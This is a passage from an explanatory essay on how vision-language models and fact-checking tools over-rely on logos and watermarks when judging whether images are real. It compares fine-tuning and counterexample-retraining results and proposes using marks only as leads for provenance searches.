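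The polygon result is still useful to a fact-checking service, because a reader who learns that a verdict rests on a logo can check the logo.

### Retraining

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than prompting. Yang and colleagues trained two open models on about 70% of the SpuriVerse cases and tested them on cases with features absent from training. The table shows percentage accuracy on the held-out original images and on ordinary questions.

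| Training examples | Llama, misleading | Qwen, misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Original misleading images | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on generated images raised Qwen's accuracy on misleading questions from 35.2% to 78.4% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by 14 points. At these rates, the training improves overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the questions a model receives are misleading. Adding ordinary questions to the training lowers that threshold to just under a fifth. Each test used only about 25 original images, so all these percentages are rough.

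Yang and colleagues interpret the worse performance on ordinary questions as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for much of their normal performance. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, since the answer suggested by the most obvious feature is wrong in every misleading training example. A model using this new shortcut could do well on the held-out cases while failing on ordinary questions.

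Fine-tuning a detector on misleading logos would carry the same danger. If every Gemini logo in the training set is on a real photograph, the model may learn that the logo means "real". If the logo is equally common on real and generated images, it doesn't help the model tell them apart, so the model loses that evidence just as it would with masking. To learn how strongly a logo indicates that an image is generated, the model needs training images in which the logo is correct about as often as it is in actual posts, and that share changes as people remove and paste logos.

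Bender and colleagues use a trained classifier's weaknesses to choose new training examples. An image generator edits each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A "teacher", either a person or another model, then judges whether the edit altered the feature that matters. If the edit changed only something irrelevant, the method adds the edited picture to the training set under its original label and retrains the classifier.

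In one test, Bender and colleagues pasted a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of celebrity portraits and varied its faintness so that it correlated with whether the person was smiling. They measured accuracy separately for smiling and serious faces, with and without the confounding tag, and averaged the four results. A classifier that relied only on the tag would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, for an average of 50%. The original classifier scored 51.3%, so it had learned little besides the tag. Training on counterexamples raised this to 79.6%, compared with 68.7% for the best rival method, even though the rival methods were given perfect information about which group each image belonged to.

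The generator's edits also changed. At first it turned "serious" into "smiling" by altering the tag, and after the retraining it altered the face.

The method is resource-intensive, and its results depend on the generator and the teacher. With two weaker generators, accuracy reached only 61% to 62%. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which people usually don't have in practice. Human teachers also worked, but Bender and colleagues tested them only on simple pictures of squares. They leave multimodal data to future work. The teacher would face a harder decision with a VLM that judges authenticity, because a watermark can be relevant evidence for that task.

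### Treating a mark as a lead

A fact-checking system can also leave the model unchanged and use a mark to start a search, but count the mark as evidence for a verdict only after the search confirms it. Full Fact and Annie Lab treated generators' watermarks this way.

The system should check each type of mark differently. For a Getty Images logo, it would search for the picture in the agency's archive and compare the original caption with the claim. For a Sora watermark, it would look for content credentials and run a reverse image search for the first post. For a fact-checker's stamp, it would find the organisation's article, check that the article is about this picture, and cite the article's evidence. Instead of "the image is labelled false", the explanation could then read "Snopes traced this photograph to a sentencing rally in Wenzhou", which a reader can check. If the search finds nothing,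 the explanation should describe the mark as unconfirmed.

Xu and colleagues' AgentFact has much of what a system needs to rely less on marks. It runs a reverse image search, sorts websites by reliability, and gives every piece of evidence an identifier and a web address, which it must cite for the points in its explanation. Removing its image component lowered its scores only slightly on RW-Post, but those images had already passed the stamp filter, so the result does not show how well AgentFact would handle a mark.

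A link in an explanation proves only that a source exists, as with the stock-photo page that AgentFact cited about the 26 supposed politicians. A stricter rule would require the linked page to describe the same picture and state the fact in question. Even then, readers could not tell from the links whether an uncited logo had influenced the verdict. Masking the mark during the visual analysis and using it only through the search result would prevent that direct influence, but this combination is an untested proposal.

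Provenance checks have other gaps besides the detector errors that Full Fact and Lead Stories found. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, points out that some commercial generators add no invisible watermark or content credentials, and that people can run open generators on their own computers without adding either. Lightly redrawing an image with a second model, as Salamon and colleagues did, can also remove the watermark. A system should therefore report a check that finds nothing as "no record found" and leave open whether the image is synthetic.

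Asking a second chatbot is a weak substitute for such a check. *Can You Trust What You See?* found that four general-purpose models from different developers tended to be right and wrong about the same images, so combining their answers helped very little. The three specialised detectors in the study did worse than all four models.
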